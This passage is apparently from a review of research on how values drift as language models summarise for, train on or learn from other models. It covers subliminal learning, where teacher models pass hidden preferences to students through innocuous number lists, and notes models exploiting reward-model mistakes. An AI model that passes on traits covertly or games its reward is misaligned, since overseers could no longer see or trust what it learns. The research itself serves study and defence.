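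The audit covered 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six recent models could identify the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65% of cases, up from 51% in an earlier pilot with older models and fewer papers. A model that recognises a famous experiment may reproduce the result it has read about. Chains that use well-known moral dilemmas would be especially vulnerable to this.

### Disagreement and disgust over 100 rounds

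In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a neutral-sounding request to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains of 100 rounds for each text and had people read some of the results. About nine of the 26 labelled facts in a news article survived, with most of the loss in the first 20 rounds. Place names survived, but hedges and quotations usually disappeared within a few rounds.

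One text, about how organisations should use personal data, comes close to the subject of values. It described three views, which stressed the benefits of access, the risks to privacy, and trust between organisations and the public, and it included the point that every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 rounds, an average of 0.9 of the three views remained, and only 59% of the texts still mentioned a trade-off. The texts had become more like guides to a framework, with numbered lists that the original lacked.

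The accounts became only somewhat more prescriptive along the chains, with the average score rising from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 (balanced) to 5 (openly prescriptive). The researchers counted a view as present only if at least two of its keywords survived, so they may have missed some paraphrases. Even so, a reader at the end of the chain would often not learn that people disagree, or why. A learner that needs to know how a community ranks privacy against access would miss the most informative part of the source.

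Moral emotion was also easily lost. The researchers wrote five versions of a social media post about leaving a job, each expressing a different emotion. An AI judge still recognised anger in 94% of the final texts from the angry version and anxiety in 96% of those from the anxious one. The disgusted version condemned the employer in moral terms, but only 4% of its final texts still expressed mainly disgust, while 61% expressed hope.

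A final request to rewrite the text for a human reader had a larger effect on anger and anxiety than the previous 100 rounds. The share of anxious posts that remained anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry posts that remained angry fell from 94% to 59%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. The change probably reflects how the model addresses people, since the content had lasted until then.

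This is nearly the reverse of what Acerbi and Stubbersfield found, as their model was biased towards negative material. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different models and instructions, and one counted surviving details while the other measured overall tone. But they show that a humanlike bias in one model's summaries is weak evidence about what a later model will keep. The chains in which people favoured morally good stories also used different materials, so they don't show whether people would have preserved the disgust better.

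About 200 people took part in each of Ghafouri and Ferrara's five reading experiments. In one, people who read the original news article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, while those who read a version from the end of a chain answered 42% correctly. But in another, people found the transmitted texts about artificial sweeteners more credible than the originals.

The effects on readers' own judgements were smaller. After reading the transmitted text about data, people were less inclined to call organisations irresponsible for failing to balance the competing concerns. Average agreement fell from 5.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Readers of a transmitted text about a controversial campus speaker were less confident in their position, but their support for hosting the speaker was about the same. Unlike the rest of the study, these results measure what people think, but only after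 a single reading, so they don't show a lasting change in values.

### Passing on rules

Rules are more like values than stories are, because a learner has to apply a rule to new cases. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied how well models pass on rules they have worked out for themselves, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the player had to match two dials to the brightness of certain lamps and press two buttons in the right order before time ran out. The layout changed in every life, so a successor couldn't win by copying earlier moves.

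In each chain, eight agents played one life each and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. Liu compared the chains with a single agent that played eight lives and kept its full history. The notes had enough space for the rules, since a note by the game's designer raised the success rate of the weakest model Liu tested from under 1% of lives to 96%.

All six models learned less in the chains. After eight generations, a chain did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. New agents that received the complete record of earlier lives did just as well as the single agent, so replacing the agent didn't cause the loss. The length of the note explained only a small part of it. When each writer could consult the full record but still had only 300 characters, the chains recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. Notes by GPT-6.1 Sol then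 contained 47% of the facts about a game, up from 24%.

Most of the loss therefore came from basing each summary on the previous one. Some rules become clear only after several lives, but each writer in an ordinary chain had seen only one life and a short note. If a writer left out an observation because it seemed unimportant, a later agent could not combine it with new evidence. Asking writers to record their evidence or list what they had ruled out made little difference.

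In a 2021 experiment that inspired Liu's design, chains of people who left one another messages about unfamiliar video games improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. Comparing this with Liu's results gives only tentative evidence that people pass on unfinished knowledge better than language models do, because the games were different and each person had two lives.

Liu's rules are facts about how to win, and the agents had no reason to object to them, so the experiment concerns knowledge rather than commitment. But a moral exception that rarely comes up poses the same difficulty, because each learner in the chain may see too few cases to recognise it. Liu's remedy is to write every summary from the original record, which resembles letting each new learner observe the original community, as in the earlier example of sharing food.

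### Values in simulated societies

In simulated societies, researchers have models play characters with particular values and talk to one another. For *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) created about 1,200 characters from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each character had a background, a way of arguing and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation.

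The characters held almost 4,000 conversations about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. A summary of each conversation, including any effect on the character's values, went into the character's memory and guided what it said next. Three models each played the whole society in separate runs, and another model judged which values the characters expressed.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
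|---|---|---|---|
| Characters that clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | 44% | 45% | 32% |
| Characters whose values drifted afterwards | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Share assigned traditional and survival values | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share judged to have them at the end | 18% | 37% | 39% |
| Share assigned balanced positions on both scales | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share judged to have them at the end | 13% | 8% | 7% |

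With all three models, the population ended up more traditional and survival-oriented than its assigned values, and fewer characters held moderate positions. This shift is measured from the values the researchers assigned to those the judge identified at the end. Most characters failed to express their assigned values from the beginning, so repeated interaction can explain only a small part of the shift. With Gemini, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 27 percentage points, while only 4% of characters drifted after their first two conversations.

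Atif and colleagues may have somewhat underestimated drift, because they compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which included those two, and the average character had only about six conversations. They also acknowledge that the judge's ratings are approximate. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the conclusion that the main failure came at the start.

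The direction of the shift is harder to interpret. Earlier studies that gave models survey questions usually found that the models leaned towards Western, liberal views, roughly the opposite of the shift here. The topics may partly explain the difference, because discussions of crop prices, unemployment benefits and retirement naturally turn to economic security. Real people discussing them might also have sounded more survival-oriented than their survey answers. The researchers compared the style and content of the conversations with human ones, but they did not compare the values expressed with those people express when debating these topics.

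These results show that a written description is an unreliable way to give a model someone else's values, even before any transmission chain begins. They concern the values that models express while playing a role, so they don't show that GPT-4o has traditional values of its own or that its values changed.

A further test suggests one reason. When the researchers removed details such as age, country and occupation and stated only the values, the share of characters that clearly expressed them rose to 71% with GPT-4o and 68% with Gemini, but only to 39% with the smaller Gemma. This test used just 82 characters, chosen to cover every combination of values evenly, so part of the improvement may come from the different mixture. But the models may also have treated the personal details as evidence against the stated values. A model told that a character is an elderly farmer may draw on what it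 has learned about elderly farmers in general, even when its instructions describe one who thinks differently.

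## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Training a new model on an older model's text changes the new model's weights, so both the text and the new model's values can drift.

### When self-training counts as iterated learning

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) connected iterated learning with self-training, in which a model learns from its own output or a predecessor's. They treated each generation as a maximising learner, which always adopts the most probable hypothesis. They proved that a long enough chain of these learners ends at a peak of the prior, typically a hypothesis more probable than its close alternatives.

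The chain therefore exaggerates the prior. Ren and colleagues point out that the chain will lose a good hypothesis even if another good one has only a slightly higher prior. A model that assigned almost equal probability to two ways of balancing honesty against kindness could end up with only one of them. However, their proof compares the chain to a method that climbs towards a peak. In the example of two norms for sharing food, teachers' mistakes caused maximising learners to keep switching between the norms, so real chains may retain more variety than the proof implies.

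The result also assumes that all generations start with the same knowledge and pass on examples rather than, for instance, scores, so it doesn't strictly apply when a weak model trains a stronger one. The formal link to language models covers in-context learning. Ren and colleagues argue less formally that training that changes the weights favours hypotheses that would produce examples like the predecessor's, because it makes those examples more probable.

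They also allow for an "interaction phase" between learning and teaching, when a person, a test or another model rejects some of the output. The chain then moves towards a peak among the hypotheses that pass. To test this, they had a version of Llama 2 write several answers to each question, had another model rank the answers by helpfulness, and trained the first model to favour the best answer over the worst. Over many rounds, its answers grew much longer. When they instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers, the growth slowed and the answers stayed helpful, but demanding too much brevity made them less helpful.

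Ren and colleagues interpret the growth as the model amplifying its own bias. But language models tend to rate longer answers higher, so the bias could have come from the judge. The model also kept its changed weights from round to round, whereas in the theory each generation starts again from the shared prior.

### Ten generations of retraining

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, followed the theory more closely. They started with 50,000 passages of human text. In each of ten generations, a model continued 50,000 short prompts, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. Every new model started from the same pretrained base model, so information passed between generations only through the text. They ran the chains with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, five times in each condition.

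They measured what share of verb forms were regular, and whether sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structures. They also tested how well the models could interpret familiar words in new combinations. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Measure | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 | Generation 10, with low-quality text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms, English | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
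| Regular verb forms, German | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Regular word forms, Turkish | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Match between meaning and structure | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new combinations | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The output became more regular over the ten generations. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten. Rare sentence types lost the most variety. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, measured as entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Sentence types that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic types such as subject-verb-object sentences.

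The match between meaning and structure improved for three generations and then declined, so a developer who checked only the third generation would have seen an improvement. Guo and colleagues explain this by two pressures that earlier work on human language had identified. Repeated learning favours systematic language because it is easier to learn, but without any need to communicate, later generations lose useful distinctions.

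The early rise might have come from the removal of inconsistencies in the human text. To test this, the researchers started other chains from artificial text with no irregular forms. The score still rose, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33. Both kinds of chain ended with almost the same score, as one would expect if the influence of the starting text was fading.

The chain's endpoint differs from what the base model writes on its own. The base model's continuations made up the first generation, and 64% of their English verb forms were regular. A chain of sampling learners should stay near that figure on average, but this one reached 87%. The sampling settings probably explain part of the difference, because they made likely words likelier and excluded the least likely ones. Regularity ended at 81% with less of this sharpening and at 92% with more.

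The relation between a form's frequency and its survival closely matched a published curve for people. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that such regularisation doesn't require a specifically human cognitive architecture. But the base models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, so the pattern could come from a prior they learned from it. If values behave the same way, context-dependent exceptions would disappear before general rules, but the experiment measured the form of language, not values.

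### What a filter keeps

In some of the chains, Guo and colleagues discarded 30% of the text in every generation. When they discarded passages at random, the match between meaning and structure ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. When a larger model chose which passages to discard, the match ended at 0.48. That model checked whether a passage was consistent, whether a reader could answer questions from it and whether its meaning survived a summary. The result was almost the same when the judge came from a different model family than the models writing the text, so the benefit didn't depend on their being related.

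*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses filtering mathematically, using simple models that choose each word based on how often it has followed the previous few words. If people and programs publish whatever is typical, the public record loses its longer patterns, until reading further back no longer helps to predict the next word. If they select for correctness, quality or novelty, some of those patterns can survive indefinitely. The proofs don't cover modern language models, but they are consistent with Guo and colleagues' finding that what a filter selects for matters more than how much it removes.

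People often lack an agreed way to score values for filtering, and Riis warns that filters on open-ended prose may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. He also distinguishes learning to produce a finished result from learning the process behind it. Removing failed attempts makes a successful proof easier to imitate but also removes evidence about how to search for one. A filter that kept only polished moral verdicts could likewise discard the doubts and reasons that help a learner apply those verdicts to new cases.

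### Replacing human data or adding to it

Model collapse is the damage caused by repeated training on generated data. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss of diversity and quality in which rare content disappears first and extra training data bring less and less improvement. The most dramatic failures often come from experiments in which generated data replace all the human data, which is unrealistic. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the loss is much smaller if developers keep the human data and add generated data to it. Riis's model shows why. If a new batch replaces a tenth of the text, a phrase missing from the batch keeps nine-tenths of its share, but if the batch replaces all the text, the phrase is permanently lost.

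Chance alone can remove something rare, even when no learner is biased against it. Riis calls this drift, as geneticists do, although it has no preferred direction. If a phrase has frequency p and a new batch contains M independent samples,

chance that the phrase is missing from the batch = (1 − p)^M

The same reasoning applies to a moral view that appears in one passage in 10,000, or about five times in a set of 50,000. Even if every model reproduced the view's frequency correctly on average, about 42% of chains that replaced all their data would lose it within ten generations. A view that appeared in one passage in 100 would almost never disappear this way. A bias against a view, or a filter that removed it, would make its loss more likely.

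Jarvis and colleagues argue that the communities most at risk are those whose languages and viewpoints are already rare in the training data. They add that new norms and social movements may not become well represented in later models. Filters meant to remove generated text could make this worse by deleting authentic but unusual language, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed. This argument is based on general results about collapse, not on a measurement of lost values.

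A value's vulnerability here depends on how often people express it, which can differ greatly from how many people hold it. An obligation that nearly everyone accepts but that rarely affects what people write is as vulnerable as a minority view.

Keeping the human data doesn't necessarily stop a shift in values. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) retrained GPT-2, a small early language model, over several generations and measured the political leaning of the sentences it completed. The completions leaned further right over the generations, even with methods that prevented collapse, including accumulating data. Different sets of neurons were associated with collapse and with the political shift, which suggests separate causes. The rightward direction may be specific to this model and its data, but the experiment shows that a chain of models can keep producing varied, fluent text while the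 political leaning of that text shifts.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but it may begin to name the cat as its favourite animal.

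Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different weights. They also offered a mathematical explanation. If the two start with the same weights, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined which kind of similarity matters. They used small models called Pythia, some of which began pretraining with different random weights or read the training text in a different order. For each pair, they compared students of an animal-loving teacher with control students of an ordinary one:

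| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student exceeded every control | Median rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same base model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger, though it is not strictly necessary. The models in the third row had the same design, training text and data order, so their inductive biases should have been very similar, yet the trait barely passed between them. When the signal is hidden in numbers, having nearly the same weights seems to be what matters, and that is a much closer resemblance than having similar biases.

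The advantage of a shared model disappeared when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. In this version of the experiment, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But part of the signal was directly about the trait, since the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded the probabilities for animal names in a related test, transfer fell sharply.

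Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named its teacher's favourite animal, the wolf, in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test, the share fell to 13%. They concluded that the effect was an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that limits how the weights can change.

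That conclusion hasn't held up, because Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a student's weights. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning can also transmit a trait but needs far more data. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the most restrictive adapter did so 87% of the time. Penalties that kept the student's weights close to their starting point also strengthened the effect. Developers therefore can't assume that limiting changes to a student's weights will block hidden traits. Transfer between different base models was again weak.

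*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for this difference. It argues that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that has the same effect as the teacher's instruction, and that parts of this direction are specific to one model.

Similarity between teacher and student can also help transmit wanted traits. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) reports that students often relied on misleading correlations more than their teachers, which had been trained to ignore them. The teachers' resistance to these correlations transferred best to students of a similar size, and starting the student from the teacher's weights helped.

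When one model teaches another, a shared starting point can make the copy more complete, but the copy can then include traits that nobody intended to pass on and that a reader of the data couldn't detect. Human values can't reach a model this way, because people and language models share no weights. If the first model has misunderstood people, a student built on a different base model may inherit less of the mistake. A learner's similarity to its teacher can therefore make it less faithful to the people the teacher learned from. So far, most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, and a complex moral error might not spread as easily.

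### How many steps real training contains

Developers now use models to write training data, choose which human text to keep, label preferences and judge answers. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced such dependencies by hand for 15 families of models. It recorded 2,778 of them and found sources up to nine links away from a finished model. In one case, the first version of Claude 4 had accidentally trained on false statements generated by Claude 3 and then repeated them.

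Many of the nine links connect websites, datasets and tests, so they don't amount to nine generations of models. The count can also leave out generations, because Hong and colleagues recommend ending a trace when it reaches another large model, and that model may itself have learned from an earlier one.

Fine-tuning datasets provide a second estimate. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that most new open datasets rework older ones or draw on the output of stronger models. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) followed 83 widely used datasets back to their sources. The average chain was 1.05 steps for general datasets and 2.92 for mathematics datasets. These averages overstate how often one model learned from another, because some steps only combined or edited existing data, but they also leave out how the models that wrote the data had been trained.

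For pretraining, the amount of generated text online matters most. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up about 30% of the internet in 2025. If 30% of every model's training text came from earlier models trained on the same mixture, 9% of the text would have at least two models in its ancestry, and less than 3% would have three or more. Earlier models were trained on less generated text, so the true figures for models trained in 2025 were probably lower.

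Together, these figures suggest that most of the data shaping a current model's values are zero to three machine-to-machine steps from people, though some are further removed. This estimate is rough because companies don't disclose all their sources. Preference labels and judgements also need to be counted separately from the text, because a model may do the ranking even when people wrote the answers, and a judge used in every generation influences training each time.

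The number of steps matters a great deal. In the example of two norms, if each learner sees three informative cases, the original community's norm has an 89% chance of surviving one step, a 72% chance of being present after three and a 25% chance after 20. Of that 25%, 20 points come from the prior alone. A laboratory chain of ten generations that replaces all its data therefore exaggerates what current training is likely to do, though it can show the direction of a slower change.

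Real training also keeps returning to human data. For a value that is a matter of degree, let c again be the fraction of the distance from the prior that survives one step, and let w be the share of each learner's observations that come directly from people. If people's values stay the same, the chain settles at a point between their value and the learners' prior:

fraction of the way to the prior = (1 − c) / (1 − c × (1 − w))

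In the earlier example with 40 observations per learner, c was about 0.91. A single learner trained only on human behaviour would move 9% of the way to its prior, while a long chain without fresh human data would move all the way. If four of each learner's 40 observations came from people, the chain would stop halfway, and if 20 did, it would stop a sixth of the way.

Even a modest share of human data thus puts a limit on drift, however long the chain. But developers have to know which data are human. Riis describes a public record that people and models increasingly write and filter together, so a text published under a person's name may already reflect a model's preferences. Judgements that developers collect directly from people, without AI assistance, are a more reliable source of human data.

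## How far fine-tuning can override a model's prior values

Fine-tuning on human judgements can help only if it changes the model. By the time developers start fine-tuning, pretraining has given the model preferences about what to say and how to weigh one concern against another. How much evidence it takes to override these preferences depends on their strength and on the training method.

### The formula for reward training

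With its penalty for moving away from the starting model, reward training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is zero if the new model gives every answer with its old probability, and it grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. A large β makes the penalty weak. The model that does best on this combined goal is the one in the formula given earlier:

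new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(β × reward)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove this and interpret the result as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior. (Their β is the penalty weight, the inverse of β here.) Their proof rewrites the goal, apart from constants, as minus the divergence between the model and this target. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so no model can do better than the target. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, so the result also covers systems that act in many steps.

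Comparing two answers shows how strongly the prior resists:

new odds = starting odds × exp(β × reward advantage)

Suppose developers want to raise an answer's probability from 1% to 99%. Its odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so β times the reward advantage must be about 9.2. For an answer that starts at one in a million, reaching 99% requires about 18.4, only twice as much.

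Reward models usually learn from comparisons, on the assumption that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log odds that people prefer the first. If nine people in ten prefer an answer, its advantage is ln 9, or about 2.2. The effect of this preference on the model depends on β, the weight that developers give to reward. With β at 1, an answer that had a probability of 1% rises to 8%. With β at 2 it rises to 45%, and with β at 5 to 99.8%. The same human judgements can therefore leave the prior nearly intact or almost entirely override it, depending on the developers' choice of β.

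Without any penalty, the best model gives only the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Suppose 51% of people prefer one way of balancing honesty against kindness, and the model starts out giving the two equal probability. Reward training raises the probability of the preferred way to 51% with β at 1, 98% with β at 100, and 100% with no penalty. A penalised model with a moderate β therefore resembles a sampling learner, and removing the penalty makes it a maximising learner.

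Korbak and colleagues stress that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, which it doesn't in practice. They report that raters in two well-known projects agreed with each other in only 68% and 72% of comparisons, and that language models can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Weakening the penalty to remove the unwanted prior therefore also removes some protection against a faulty reward.

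Training may also fall short of the ideal end point that the formula describes. Developers typically reward answers the model itself produces, so they may never get to reward an answer it almost never gives. If the starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it, as with the human rules outside a learner's hypotheses.

### Reward models with preferences of their own

The reward in this formula comes from a model that also has a prior. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They asked each model 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world, and ranked 263 one-word answers by the scores it gave them. Psychologists had already sorted these words into agency words, such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

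When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect approval and not just how familiar a word is. The differences were of medium size, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. They were also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers in both families, by an average of 5 to 0 for Gemma and 3.7 to 2.3 for Llama.

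The families also differed on other moral words. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the other differences are harder to interpret.

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already showed the same contrast in the probabilities they gave to the words. The researchers also used the reward formula in reverse. If someone had made Llama by reward training from Gemma, the reward for each answer would have been, up to a constant and a scale factor,

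log (probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

They weighted these values so that words neither model would ever produce didn't dominate the results. Across 21 pairs of models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" always scored above "Love", and the gap was generally wider in larger models.

The ten reward models differed in more than their base, so the researchers also trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion weights and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The researchers also varied the size of a second set of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and the source of the data mattered little.

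Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons isn't a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and the gap between it and the other two didn't close after 100,000 comparisons. Publicly available reward models trained by another group still showed a large gap after more than 630,000. That group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

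Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones. The controlled runs used small models and a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. The most important limit for faithful transmission is that the study measured how the models differ from each other, not how far either is from people. Even if Llama and Gemma had ended up with identical rankings, both could still have been wrong about what people value.

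The same bias can also count twice if the reward model and the language model share a starting point. Suppose a language model favours individual freedom over family ties by 4 to 1 in some dilemmas, and the people who supply the comparisons are evenly divided. An unbiased reward model would leave the odds at 4 to 1. But if the reward model inherits some of the same leaning and gives freedom an advantage of 0.5, and β is 2, the odds rise to about 11 to 1, so training on human judgements moves the model further from the people who made them.

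### The stage at which values change

Korbak and colleagues treat the pretrained model as the prior, but developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before reward training. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize the model for moving away from the base model, so it can replace the prior that reward training starts from.

Bhatia and colleagues tracked the stances of four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, by asking each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics at regular points in training. GPT-4o classified the answers. When they fine-tuned one Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with an earlier chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. A copy fine-tuned on Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks and answers, became 15 points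 more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral.

The models shifted toward the stances most common in their fine-tuning data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, so the models acquired stances that nobody had chosen for them. Other language models also wrote much of the data, which makes it a doubtful record of human values.

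Since standard comparisons contain so little contrast in values, later training on them barely changed these stances. To test whether the methods could do more with better data, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts, one for each side of an issue. They then tried three methods on one of the Llama models and measured its support for immigration:

- Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised support by 53 points when the data favoured it. When the data favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed, it moved only part of the way.
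- Proximal policy optimisation, which uses a reward model and a penalty, changed support by two points or less in either direction. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts.
- SimPO, which has no penalty for leaving the starting model, raised support by 15 points. It stops pushing once the preferred answer leads by a set margin, so the penalty isn't the only thing that can limit a change.

The first result suggests that the content of the data matters a lot. Fewer than 10,000 comparisons about a disputed issue shifted a model's stance substantially, while Christian and colleagues' reward models needed about 100,000 general comparisons to converge. The experiments measured different things in different kinds of model, so the ratio means little. But we would expect such a gap if only a small share of general comparisons were informative about any particular value.

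Bhatia and colleagues found rapid change when they compared a model with its own earlier versions. Christian and colleagues found a lasting influence of pretraining when they compared two models after the same training. These results are compatible because training can move two models a long way in the same direction and still leave a gap between them.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observed both effects in one experiment, reported in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used short scenes, such as one where someone has baked a bad cake and asks a knowledgeable friend what it was like. The prompt gives the model the friend's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices, they estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, to being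 kind and to how the speaker comes across. The method relies on a theory psychologists developed to explain how people choose polite replies.

The researchers trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two sets of preferences with two training methods, making eight combinations. The models changed most in the first quarter of preference training. One set emphasised harmlessness and generally made models give more weight to kindness, while the other emphasised truthfulness and instruction-following and made them more informative. But Qwen remained more informative than Llama whichever set they used.

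The models did converge on one measure, which runs from 0, for a speaker who wants to seem purely kind, to 1, for a speaker who wants to seem purely informative. Proximal policy optimisation brought all four combinations of model and data to about 0.7. In the original experiment, people trying to be informative scored 0.49, and those trying to be both informative and kind scored 0.36. The comparison is rough, because the people had explicit goals and used a different rating scale. Still, it shows how training can remove a difference between models without bringing them to the human balance between kindness and informativeness.

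Murthy and colleagues started from models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the lasting differences may not all come from pretraining. They also trained for only one pass through the data, and more training might have narrowed the gap further.

### Which values move most easily

Changing some of a model's values may not require retraining. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, turned answers to the World Values Survey into scores on ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as power, tradition and benevolence. For two small models, they looked for the least demanding method that moved each score by a meaningful amount, judged against typical differences between countries. From least to most demanding, the methods were changing the instructions, asking the model to reason first, and fine-tuning. If all three failed, they called the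 value "pre-train locked".

Of the 20 combinations of model and value, 12 needed only new instructions, two needed reasoning and five needed fine-tuning. The remaining case, tradition in a Qwen model, was classed as locked. Supervised fine-tuning still moved its score by 0.23, close to the 0.26 shift that counted as a success for another value. The researchers classed it as locked because instructions, reasoning and fine-tuning had failed, which isn't direct evidence that more pretraining would succeed.

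When the researchers repeated the exercise with different data, the least intensive method that worked was the same in 14 of the 20 cases. All 12 values that had needed only instructions still did, but four of the five that had seemed to need fine-tuning now changed with instructions alone. The study's text and tables are also inconsistent about which method some values need, including power in the Qwen model. The study therefore gives better evidence that many survey answers are easy to change than it does about which values are deeply rooted.

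However, a model can follow new instructions without learning a value. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) asked ten models to take a critical view of various values. All ten readily criticised six of them: stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, conformity and tradition. They defended the others more. The models could also prioritise power or conformity on request while their own assessment of these values stayed neutral or negative. Testing whether a model can follow a value therefore might not show whether the model endorses it.

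Zhang and colleagues also compared models with people directly. Twelve leading commercial models were an average distance of 0.98 from the average human profile, compared with an average distance of 0.53 between people. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made a model's answers more consistent, but the direction in which they moved varied between model families. Qwen's answers moved almost directly towards the human average, while those of early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. These distances rely on surveys written for people, and a model's answers may not match its behaviour. Still, the results suggest that fine-tuning can strongly affect a model's values without making them more typical of people.

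### Reversion under later training

A value that fine-tuning has taught may not survive the next round of fine-tuning. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to spring back towards their pretraining behaviour. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. If one model has to compress several sets of text and someone adds a small new one, their theorem implies approximately:

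loss of fit to a set ∝ 1 / size of the set

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, training on additional data damages the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same force.

The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text and a model that fits all the datasets at once. Real training uses the datasets one after another, and networks often forget what they learned earlier, so the size of the pretraining set can't be the whole explanation.

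In the first of two tests of the idea, they saved several versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers was easier in every case, as measured by training loss. The difference was sometimes clear (0.17 against 0.23) and sometimes tiny (0.2320 against 0.2327).

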